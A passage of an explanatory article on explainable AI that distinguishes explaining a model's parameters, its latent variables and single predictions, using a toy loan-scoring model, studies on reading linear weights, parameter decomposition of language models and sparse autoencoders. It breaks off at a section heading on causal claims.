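# Choosing the target of an explanation in explainable AI: global parameters, latent variables or single predictions

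## What can an explanation of a model explain?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a function from inputs to outputs. A developer chooses its general form, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained model may predict very well even though its developers have little idea how it does so. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, contains about 50 million of these numbers and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations per picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Nobody can take in all of that, so anyone who explains such a model has to choose what to explain.

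An explanation of a trained model can target its parameters, its latent variables or a single prediction. The parameters are the numbers that training sets, such as the weights of a neural network, and they are the same for every input. The latent variables are the quantities the model computes between input and output, such as the activation of one unit in a network, and their values depend on the input. A prediction is the model's output for one input. In symbols, a simple network with parameters θ takes an input x, computes a latent variable h = g(x; θ), and then computes an output ŷ = k(h; θ).

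The target of an explanation is the thing it is meant to explain, which philosophers of science call the explanandum. It can be a model's global parameters, its latent variables or a single prediction. Researchers have not studied the three equally. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that most of the methods explain single predictions. Work on latent variables has grown a great deal since, but work on parameters has lagged behind. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, observe that researchers have found substantial structure in the intermediate representations of networks but made little progress on how the parameters compute with them.

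### A loan model with two applicants

A model small enough to work by hand is enough to pull the three targets apart. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income i, debt d (in the same units as income) and a region flag r, which is 1 for people who live in a certain region and 0 for everyone else. The model computes

h = max(0, d − i + r)

s = 1 − h

and approves the loan if the score s is at least 0. The parameters are the weights in the formula for h (−1 on income, 1 on debt, 1 on region) together with the constant 1 and the weight −1 on h in the formula for s. The only latent variable is h. It behaves like a common type of unit in neural networks, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

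Two people from the flagged region apply.

| Applicant | i | d | r | h | s | Decision | Decision with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approved | approved (s = 1) |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | refused | approved (s = 0.5) |

According to its parameters, this model gives region the same importance for every applicant. The weight on region is 1, as large as the weight on debt.

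Nobody can tell from the value of the latent variable h alone whether region contributed to it, because h combines region, debt and income in a single number. B has h = 1.5, but so would an applicant from outside the region whose debt exceeded income by 1.5.

For single predictions, whether region matters depends on the applicant. It doesn't matter for A, because the sum d − i + r is −1 with the flag and −2 without it, and the formula turns both into zero. For B, changing only r from 1 to 0 turns the refusal into an approval.

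All of these answers are correct. An auditor can report a weight of 1 for region, and a loan officer can tell A that region made no difference. They would seem to contradict each other only if both said they were explaining "the model" without specifying whether they meant its weights or its prediction for A.

### Target, explaining factor, audience and form

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) trace much of the confusion in the field to researchers not specifying what they are explaining. They ask researchers to state the target separately from the explaining factor (the explanans), which is what researchers use to account for the target. Their examples of targets are the model's prediction, the real-world quantity it predicts, and an intermediate element of the model. Their explaining factors are the model's inputs, the real-world predictors behind those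 inputs, all or part of the dataset, and intermediate elements of the model.

Intermediate elements belong on both lists because they can either explain something or be explained. In "The model refused B because h was above 1", h explains a prediction, which is the target. In "h was 1.5 because B's debt, plus 1 for the region, exceeded B's income by 1.5", h is the target. The same is true of parameters, since someone can cite the weight on region to explain B's refusal. So a method that examines the inside of a model does not necessarily have the inside as its target.

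Freiesleben and König also want researchers to be clear about how the explaining factor is connected to the target. The connection may be a mere association, or it may be causal, so that the factor makes a difference to the target. Region makes a difference to B's refusal, as one can check by changing r. Observing that the model refuses more people from the region than from elsewhere would be weaker evidence of a causal connection. If people in the region also tended to carry more debt, refusals would cluster there even if the model gave region zero weight.

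Papers differ in what they call the "explanans". In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) define an explanation as a process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand them, and call whatever that process produces the explanans. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, adopts this terminology and illustrates it with an image classifier. The classification of one picture is the explanandum, an algorithm called GradCAM is the explanation, and the heatmap it produces is the explanans. In Freiesleben and König's usage, the explanans would be the regions of the picture that the heatmap highlights. It is less confusing to call those regions the explaining factor and the heatmap the form of the explanation, because listing the same regions in a table or describing them in a sentence would change neither the target nor the explaining factor.

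Palacio and colleagues usefully require the target to be a plain fact about the model, such as the value of a parameter or the gradient of the model's error on a given input. They treat the meaning that people attach to the result as a separate step, which they call interpretation. For example, the loan model's weight of 1 on region is a fact, but the claim that the lender treats people from the region unfairly is an interpretation and needs further argument.

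The audience for an explanation often influences what needs explaining but does not determine it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) discusses an explanation's recipient, information content and role under separate headings, and gives a medical example. A patient might hear that their blood sugar is too high, while the doctor gets a fuller account of an unusual relation between several blood values. Both explanations have the same target, a single prediction, but differ in detail. A hospital or drug regulator may care less about any individual patient and want to know what patterns the system has learned from many of them, which is a different target.

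Some formal definitions don't specify what about the model is to be explained. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model M in a language L, for an audience A and a purpose P. L, A and P describe the circumstances of the explanation, and M is simply the model. Two developers who are both debugging the loan model, and who both want an answer in plain English, might still be asking about different things, one about the weight on region and the other about B. "Debugging" is too imprecise a purpose to distinguish these questions, though a sufficiently precise one usually will.

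### Global and local explanations

Textbooks and surveys most often divide explanations into local and global ones. For a model f, an input x and an explanation method e, Nauta and colleagues define a local explanation as e(f(x)), which explains one prediction, and a global explanation as e(f), which explains the model as a whole. Schuster and Boge (2025) likewise write in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that the choice between a local and a global technique determines whether what is explained is a single prediction or the entire model.

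The term "global" is less clear than "local" because it can refer to a description of either a model's parameters or its behaviour. A description of behaviour covers how outputs depend on inputs across a whole population or input space, regardless of the parameters that produce it. Both kinds of description apply to every applicant rather than to a single case, which is presumably why they share a name.

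The loan model approves an applicant exactly when d − i + r is at most 1. People outside the region may therefore owe up to 1 more than they earn, while people inside it may owe no more than they earn. The region flag changes the decision only for those whose debt exceeds their income by more than 0 and by at most 1. B, at 0.5, is one of them. The rule is a complete account of the model's behaviour, and it does not depend on how the model arrives at its decisions. If a programmer doubled all three weights in the formula for h and halved the weight on h in the formula for s, every applicant would get the same score as before. The rule would still be correct, but an account of the parameters would have to change because the weight on region would now be 2.

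*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's own. The one-line rule for the loan model is behaviourally faithful as far as decisions go, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because it has no intermediate steps.

A global explanation can target a model's behaviour even when the method starts from single cases. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) compares two kinds of plot that show this. An individual conditional expectation plot shows how the output for one case changes as one input varies. A partial dependence plot averages these curves over many cases. When r changes from 0 to 1, applicant A's score stays at 1 and applicant B's falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Their average score falls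 from 0.75 to 0.25, a drop of half a point that neither applicant would experience. The averaged curve is a global explanation, yet it contains no parameter of the model.

Latent variables have no settled place in the local/global scheme, because a statement about one can cover a single case ("B's h is 1.5") or all cases ("h measures how far debt exceeds income, with a surcharge for the region, and is never below zero"). Taxonomies by researchers who study the inside of networks tend to give latent variables their own heading. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explanations of a network's processing, which explain why a particular input leads to a particular output, from explanations of its representations, which describe what information the network contains. They compare the former to a program's execution trace and the latter to its internal data structures. The division is imperfect because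 their processing category includes both methods that approximate a network around one input and decision trees that imitate the entire network, which describe whole-model behaviour.

Samek and Müller divide explanations more finely, into explanations of learned representations, of individual predictions and of model behaviour, and explanations by representative examples. For model behaviour, they describe a study of an image classifier in which researchers made a heatmap for each of many pictures that the model had labelled "horse" and then grouped similar heatmaps, which produced four groups. In one group the model relied on the horse and its rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two it relied on a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of the horse photographs. No single heatmap could have shown how many strategies the model used. The last category,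 representative examples, doesn't fit well with the others because it names an explaining factor rather than a target. Training examples can be used to explain either a prediction or the model's general behaviour.

Neither of these schemes has a separate category for parameters, but *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) does. It surveys more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks and sorts methods by the part they help to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations. It leaves out methods aimed at inputs, outputs or the model as a whole, so it covers only the parts that the local/global split doesn't clearly separate.

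Weights and activations should be distinguished because activations represent information, while weights read, transform and write it (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features*). In the loan model, the activation 1.5 represents information about B, and the weights −1, 1 and 1 are the fixed rule for computing such numbers. Latent variables can themselves be defined in several ways. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have tried to explain networks by single neurons, learned features, circuits of interacting components and patterns across whole populations of units. They advise treating the choice as a hypothesis to test, since a pattern spread over many units may be invisible in any one of them.

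Readers with a background in statistics will know "global" and "local" in yet another sense. In Bayesian modelling the words describe which data a hidden quantity belongs to. Hoffman, Blei and colleagues (2012), in *Stochastic Variational Inference*, consider models with observations x₁ to x_N, global variables β that all observations share, and a local variable z_n for each observation, so that, for fixed settings α, the joint probability splits up as

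p(x, z, β | α) = p(β | α) ∏ p(x_n, z_n | β).

If the model sorts data points into bell-shaped clusters, then β holds the clusters' proportions, means and variances, and z_n is the unknown cluster label of the nth point. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) follows the same convention and uses "local parameters" and "latent variables" interchangeably. The parallel with a neural network is close, since weights are shared and activations belong to individual cases. But a Bayesian statistician does not know β or z_n and infers a probability distribution for both, whereas the network calculates h directly from an applicant's data. The two fields also use "global" differently. A general account of what h encodes is a global explanation in the XAI sense, although a Bayesian would call h a local variable.

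### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Freiesleben and König's list of targets includes both the model's prediction and the real quantity that the model predicts, which are easy to confuse. The formula for h fully explains why the model refused B, but it may be irrelevant to whether and why B would have failed to repay, for instance if the lender chose the weights by guesswork.

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) distinguishes XAI in the narrow sense, the study of how models work, from XAI in the broad sense, which also covers using models to learn about the things they were trained on. The same method can serve both purposes. LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input. It helps to explain the complicated model's decisions when people apply it to cases they already understand. If the model predicts reliably in a field where people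 understand little, the features that LIME picks out may instead be clues to a mechanism in that field.

Boge and Mosig think that some methods belong only to the broad sense. In their example from particle physics, researchers statistically removed information about certain physical quantities from a network's data, and its performance collapsed. The network must have been using that information, but the test did not show how it had acquired or stored it. Whether this falls outside the narrow sense is debatable, since which information a model uses is surely a fact about the model, even if it doesn't explain the model's inner workings.

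Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, associate a different attitude with each of the two questions. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or legal and ethical norms. A scientist, once the auditing is done, trusts the model enough to learn from it. An auditor has good reason to test the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in reality, but a scientist mostly does not.

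Their running example is a researcher who wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematics skills, using data from Portuguese schools. She starts with a linear model, which predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese and adds 0.77 for each additional point in Portuguese. Both numbers correspond to something about pupils. She then trains a neural network on all the available information about the pupils, and the mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. But the network's individual weights don't correspond to anything about pupils, so it would be a mistake to interpret them as she did the 0.77.

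She can still use the behaviour of the whole network. For each Portuguese grade, she averages the network's predictions over the pupils with that grade to estimate their expected mathematics grade. The estimate is fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but poor outside that range, where a different model might give a quite different curve. Even where the estimate is good, it describes an association and does not show that better Portuguese causes better mathematics.

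Hu and colleagues reach a similar position from studying the inner mechanisms of models. A network may predict accurately using computations quite unlike the process that produced its training data, so they treat a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, to be tested on independent evidence. The lender could run such a test by comparing the repayment records of borrowers inside and outside the region who have equal income and debt.

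## What do you learn from explaining a model's parameters?

The parameters of a model are the same for every input, so an explanation of them also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Whether anyone can follow such an explanation depends on the kind of model. In some models each parameter has a plain meaning, but in a deep neural network hardly any do, so researchers first have to split the weights into parts that people can understand.

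### Models with readable parameters

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so each weight is how much the output changes when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. An additive model is more flexible because it gives each input a curve instead of a weight. Its output is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so a reader can look at the curves one at a time. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements, and the first statement that fits a case determines the prediction.

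The loan model isn't quite linear, because it replaces negative values of h with zero, but its weights are still easy to read aloud. Take the applicant's debt, subtract income, and add 1 for people from the region. If the result is above zero, subtract it from 1 to get the score. Otherwise the score is 1. Somebody who reads the model this way learns that living in the region costs an applicant as much as one extra unit of debt, and that no income, however high, can raise a score above 1. As a rule list, the model's approval rule looks like this:

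1. If debt exceeds income by more than 1, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant lives outside the region, approve.
3. Otherwise, if debt exceeds income, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Even one nonlinear step makes weights harder to interpret. If the lender dropped the step that turns negative values into zero, the score would be s = 1 − (d − i + r). Every weight and every decision would stay the same, but the region flag would lower applicant A's score from 3 to 2, whereas in the original model it has no effect on A's score. A weight inside a network describes an effect only on the next step of the calculation, not on the output as in a linear model.

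Readable weights can expose a fault before it causes harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a linear model of apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers could see from this weight that the model would badly overprice an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so they invented one for an experiment. They say this analysis would have been harder with a black-box model.

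### How to misread a weight

Different weights can produce exactly the same model. Doubling the weights inside h and halving the weight on h left every applicant's score unchanged, and any positive number c would work in place of 2, because max(0, cz) equals c · max(0, z). So one lender's model can have a larger region weight than another's without penalising the region more. It is safer to report the ratio of the region weight to the debt weight, which stays at 1, or the product of the region weight and the weight on h, which stays at −1. In a large network of such units, a programmer could rescale each unit separately and reorder the units within a layer, so a vast number of parameter settings compute the same function.

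The size of a weight also depends on the units of its input. If the lender records money in units a tenth as large, the numbers for income and debt become ten times larger, and their weights must shrink to −0.1 and 0.1 to compensate. The region weight stays at 1, so region now looks ten times as important as debt, although the lender treats everyone as before.

A more serious mistake is to assume that an input with a large weight is informative about what the model predicts. Suppose that x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e, where y is the quantity to predict and e is noise unrelated to y. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly because the noise cancels. Its weight on x₂ is −1, equal in magnitude to its weight on x₁, even though x₂ alone carries no information about y.

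In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call inputs like x₂ suppressor variables and argue that they are common in real data. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees the weight on age might wrongly conclude that age is associated with the disease.

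A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. In a noisier version of the example, x₁ is y plus one noise term and x₂ is another noise term, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ for the two terms and correlation c between them. In the best linear model, the weight on x₂ divided by the weight on x₁ is −c · s₁/s₂. If the correlation is 0.5 and s₁ is ten times as large as s₂, the weight on x₂, which is uninformative on its own, is five times as large in magnitude as the weight on the informative x₁.

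The region flag in the loan model could be a suppressor. Everyone in the region might receive a housing allowance of 1 that goes straight to the landlord but that the lender records as income. Recorded income i would then be disposable income plus r, so d − i + r would equal debt minus disposable income. The weight of 1 on region would cancel out the allowance, and the model would treat two people with the same debt and disposable income alike wherever they lived. An auditor couldn't tell this from the weights, because they are the same whether or not the allowance exists.

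Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. They note that the output of x₁ − x₂ is statistically independent of x₂, and that changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed creates a case that the process behind the data could never produce. Their doubt seems too strong, because the model needs x₂ to remove the noise and in that sense certainly uses it. But the weight doesn't establish an association between x₂ and y. To judge that, a reader needs to know how the inputs relate to one another in the data. As Haufe and colleagues point out, this applies to simple "interpretable" models as much as to complicated ones.

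A partial remedy for linear models is to look at how each input covaries with the model's output. In the example, the covariance of x₂ with the output is zero, while that of x₁ equals the variance of y. Pattern, a method Haufe and others proposed in 2014, correctly rejects suppressors in both examples. But according to Haufe and colleagues, methods of this family either don't apply to nonlinear models or do poorly in tests on nonlinear data.

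### Describing behaviour without looking at the parameters

Descriptions of whole-model behaviour avoid the rescaling problem because they depend only on inputs and outputs. However, unlike parameters, they depend heavily on the choice of inputs.

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to a complicated model's outputs on a sample of cases. The usual measure of its quality is how closely the two models agree on those cases. If everyone in a sample of loan applicants owes no more than they earn, the loan model approves them all, and the surrogate "approve everyone" agrees with it perfectly. But this surrogate omits region, which would affect the loan model's decisions once people with larger debts applied.

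In a partial dependence plot, the average for a value v of the chosen input is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other inputs of case k), summed over the n cases.

The average can include combinations of inputs that never occur. Suppose five applicants from outside the region have incomes of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each owes 1 less than they earn. All five have a score of 1. To calculate partial dependence at a debt of 5, the method gives that debt to all five, including the person who earns 2. The values of h become 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the average score falls to −0.2. At a debt of 1, the average is 1. The plot therefore slopes steeply downwards because it includes cases where debt exceeds income, although none of the five applicants owes more than they earn.

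Accumulated local effects are an alternative designed for inputs that vary together. The method divides the input's range into short intervals. For the cases in each interval, it calculates the average change in the output when the input moves from one end of the interval to the other, and it adds up these averages. With intervals one unit wide, none of the five applicants' scores would change, and the plot would be flat. The flat plot better describes how the model treats its actual applicants, but an auditor who wants to know what the model would do with a low earner who has large debts will learn more from partial dependence.

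Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy drops when someone shuffles one input's values among the cases. Rescaling doesn't affect it, but it doesn't solve the suppressor problem. If x₂ is shuffled in the model x₁ − x₂, each case gets another case's noise, and the mean squared error rises from zero to twice the variance of e, so x₂ counts as important. Haufe and colleagues list permutation importance among several popular tests that score explanations higher for highlighting suppressors. It can also miss effects that are plain from the weights. If nobody in the data lives in the region, shuffling the region flag changes nothing and its importance is zero, but the flag still has a weight of 1, which will affect any future applicant who lives there.

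### Do people benefit from seeing the weights?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first experiment, they divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a linear model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded predictions on ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour between the four groups on those apartments had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

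After ten practice apartments, participants evaluated twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions best (p < 0.001). But they didn't follow the model any more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden coefficients (p = 0.5). This mattered because participants' own estimates were, on average, less accurate than the model's.

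The model overpriced the last two apartments, which were unusual. One was the invented apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though their screens showed the coefficient that caused the error. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

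Visible coefficients may have made people worse at correcting the model's errors by distracting them from the odd combination of rooms, or because people who had already worked out the model's high price anchored on it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before seeing a model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. This result fits both explanations, because participants now had their own first estimates in front of them. In the fourth experiment, 800 people no longer had to guess the model's prediction, which removed one source of anchoring, but visible coefficients again made them worse at correcting the errors. When the researchers added a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, they found no significant difference between visible and hidden coefficients (p = 0.996 for one apartment and 0.101 for the other). Distraction therefore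 seems to explain at least part of the effect.

The participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task, and professionals might do better. Some of the coefficients were also easy to misread. The eight-input model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to compensate for its overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the negative weight was a mistake. Still, the experiments show that displaying a model's parameters can improve people's ability to predict its output without improving their ability to notice its errors.

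### Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

A language model has too many weights to display, and most of them mean little individually. A computation can involve many units in several layers, and each of those units can take part in many other computations. Parameter decomposition tries to find more meaningful parts. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ, and tries to split θ into a sum of components P₁, P₂, …, each meant to perform one computation.

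Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for such components. They should sum to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts from arbitrary components and repeats the following steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for a given input.
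2. Add up only the k components that contribute most, and run the network with that sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components so that this output moves closer to the original network's output, the sum of all components moves closer to θ, and each active component involves fewer layers and fewer independent directions.

The method worked on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. One of them compresses five inputs into two hidden dimensions, so its ideal decomposition has five parts, one for each input. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, could find at most two. The new method found all five, pointing in almost exactly the right directions but about 11% too small. It also required a lot of computation, since every component was as large as the whole network, and it often failed if the researchers chose a poor value for k.

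Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation the method needs and made it more reliable. They split each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ. Each piece detects one direction v_c in its input and writes a corresponding amount of one direction u_c to its output. They train small auxiliary networks, instead of choosing k, to predict how necessary each piece is for a given input x. This "causal importance", g_c(x), ranges from 0 to 1, and the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c(x) and 1. Training rewards pieces that leave the output unchanged after this scaling, as well as low values of g_c(x).

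The loan model, with its weights on income, debt and region as the three pieces, shows why we need to remove pieces in different combinations. For applicant A, removing all three weights leaves h at zero and the score at 1, so testing only that combination would wrongly suggest that A's approval depends on none of them. If only the income weight is removed, h becomes 2 and the model rejects A. Keeping the income weight is enough to preserve A's score, even if any part of the other two is removed. B's score requires all three weights, since removing any one of them changes it.

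The stochastic method recovered the known parts of the toy networks, with sizes within about 3% of the correct values, but it disagreed with its predecessor about a network that computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The earlier method had split that network's output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one for each function, while the stochastic method found a single component that took up the whole matrix. Its developers think the earlier answer came from a badly chosen k. The disagreement shows how hard it is to check these decompositions, since the two methods have the same aims and the mechanisms of this small network were supposed to be known. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes the reverse-engineering of a version of this network, which should provide a more reliable answer for testing such methods.

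In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a whole language model for the first time, apart from the matrices that convert words to and from activations. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Removing components at random seldom finds the most damaging combinations, so the new version also uses gradients to search for the removals that change the output most. This makes it harder for a decomposition to reproduce the right outputs without reflecting how the network works. Without such tests, one could create a lookup table by inventing a separate component for every training example that reproduced the right output for it.

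The method produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many have recognisable roles. One responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and two others together direct attention to recent words. This pair is spread over several attention heads, so studying heads one at a time, as researchers usually do, would have split it up.

The reconstruction is far from complete. The original model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is 2.71. The error is 2.72 with all the pieces present, but rises to 2.94 with only those the method considers necessary, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for damaging removals does little harm, but after 320 search steps the output bears almost no relation to the original. A small explanation can also mislead. In a case study of closing brackets, 14 pieces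 were enough to predict the bracket correctly when everything else was switched off, but they failed completely when the search could switch supposedly unnecessary pieces back on. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that their diagrams show which pieces influence which others, but not the full calculation that connects them.

Knowing what a piece of a model's parameters does can make it possible to change the model by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model tended to complete them as surprised faces. They had deliberately picked an easy case, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

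Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what a network uses for chosen inputs and putting the rest of its weights into one catch-all component. For code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, this took about 7% of the computation of fully decomposing the same four-layer model. In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, they found components that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the standard abbreviations in Python. When they exchanged the output directions of two pairs of these components, the model swapped the abbreviations and otherwise behaved almost as before. The decomposition had not been trained to allow such a swap, so its success is good evidence that the components correspond to something real in the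 network, at least for short memorised phrases.

It is less certain that there is only one correct set of pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random starting points matched only moderately, with average cosine similarities of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. Their targeted decompositions matched much better. But the targeted pieces describe only what the weights do with the chosen inputs, and the method may miss some mechanisms if a network has redundant ones for a task.

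Cao and colleagues have worked with much larger models by tying each piece of a weight matrix to a pattern in the network's activations. They learn the patterns at the same time as the pieces, with a method like a sparse autoencoder's. They train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. They tested this on one matrix from each of three language models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about eight billion parameters. They decomposed all 72 matrices only in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model.

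To measure how understandable the pieces were, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four examples that activated a piece and one that didn't belong, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time on Qwen-3-8B, compared with 22% for the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues and 20% for random guessing. They left out the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and survive removal in any combination, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects on their measures. Their pieces are easier to understand and edit, but there is less reason to regard them as a complete account of the weights.

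Another approach is to train a network in which most weights are zero, so that the weights are readable from the start. Each unit then has few connections, and a person can follow them one by one. Cao and colleagues cite *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) as an example. On its own, this approach doesn't help explain a network that has already been trained. It also doesn't prevent the misreadings that affect linear models, since a nonzero weight may still belong to a suppressor.

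## What do you learn from explaining latent variables?

A network has far fewer latent variables than parameters. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, has more than two billion parameters, but each of its 26 layers passes on only 2,304 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). A network also computes the same variables for every input, so working out what one represents can help explain many predictions. The loan model, for example, computes every decision from h.

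Unfortunately, latent variables don't come with labels. A single unit in a language model is usually polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network fits in more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. If the vector v holds all the activations of a layer, the hypothesis is that

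v = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_m f_m

where each f is the direction of one concept and each c is how strongly that concept is present. The number of concepts, m, is much larger than the number of units, but almost all the c's are zero for any one input.

### Probes, concept vectors and bottlenecks

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about sentiment, researchers record its activations v on texts that people labelled positive or negative. They then fit a vector w so that σ(w · v) is close to 1 for positive texts and close to 0 for negative ones, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on new texts, the layer contains information about sentiment.

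The network may not use the information that a probe finds in its latent variables h. If older applicants tend to have less debt, a probe could predict an applicant's age from h better than chance, although the loan model never receives anyone's age.

A concept vector is a direction that stands for a concept. The simplest way to get one is to subtract averages:

w = (mean of v over examples with the concept) − (mean of v over examples without it)

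The size of w · v then indicates how strongly the concept is present in a new input. Researchers can also add a multiple of w to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering. Steering changes the computation, so unlike a probe, it can test whether adding w moves the output towards the concept.

The developers of a concept-bottleneck model choose the concepts before training. They make the network predict those concepts first and compute its output from them, so the latent variables have names from the start. But *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers need to know in advance which concepts will be useful.

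### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without any labelled examples. It is a separate network that turns the activations v into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct v from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc v + b_enc)

v̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, as the loan model does. Each column of W_dec is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and the matching entry of z is the feature's activation. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise the average of

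L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and a larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate reconstruction. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the K largest entries. Unlike parameter decomposition, the method leaves the network's weights alone and breaks up only what they produce.

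A typical sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask it to describe what the texts have in common. They then check whether a language model can use the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score. Early work on small models found features with clear descriptions, such as "Arabic text".

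The features can also supply the concepts for a bottleneck model. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a method that applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. The method names each discovered concept using CLIP's representations of words, then trains a bottleneck model on the named concepts. Developers don't have to choose the concepts themselves, but they rely on the names being accurate.

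Another option is to train the language model itself to have sparse activations. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the individual neurons of such a model had an average automated interpretability score of 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. An ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667, and a narrower one 0.565.

### A wrong label that passes its tests

Suppose an analyst labels h "debt strain" and takes this to mean that h is above zero when debt exceeds income. The label is correct for every applicant from outside the region. Inside the region, it is wrong only for people whose debt equals their income or is less than 1 below it. The label might get an excellent score on a typical sample of applicants.

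The analyst then tests whether h matters by lowering applicant B's h from 1.5 to 0.5. The score rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model approves the loan. The analyst might conclude that the model refused B because of debt strain.

But 0.5 is the value h would have had for B without the region flag, so the analyst has cancelled the effect of region and attributed the result to debt. The experiment shows that h controls the decision, but not what h represents. To find that out, the analyst needs to vary the inputs one at a time and watch h. Changing r from 1 to 0 lowers h by 1 even though debt and income stay the same, which should never happen if h measures debt strain.

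### Three levels of causal claim

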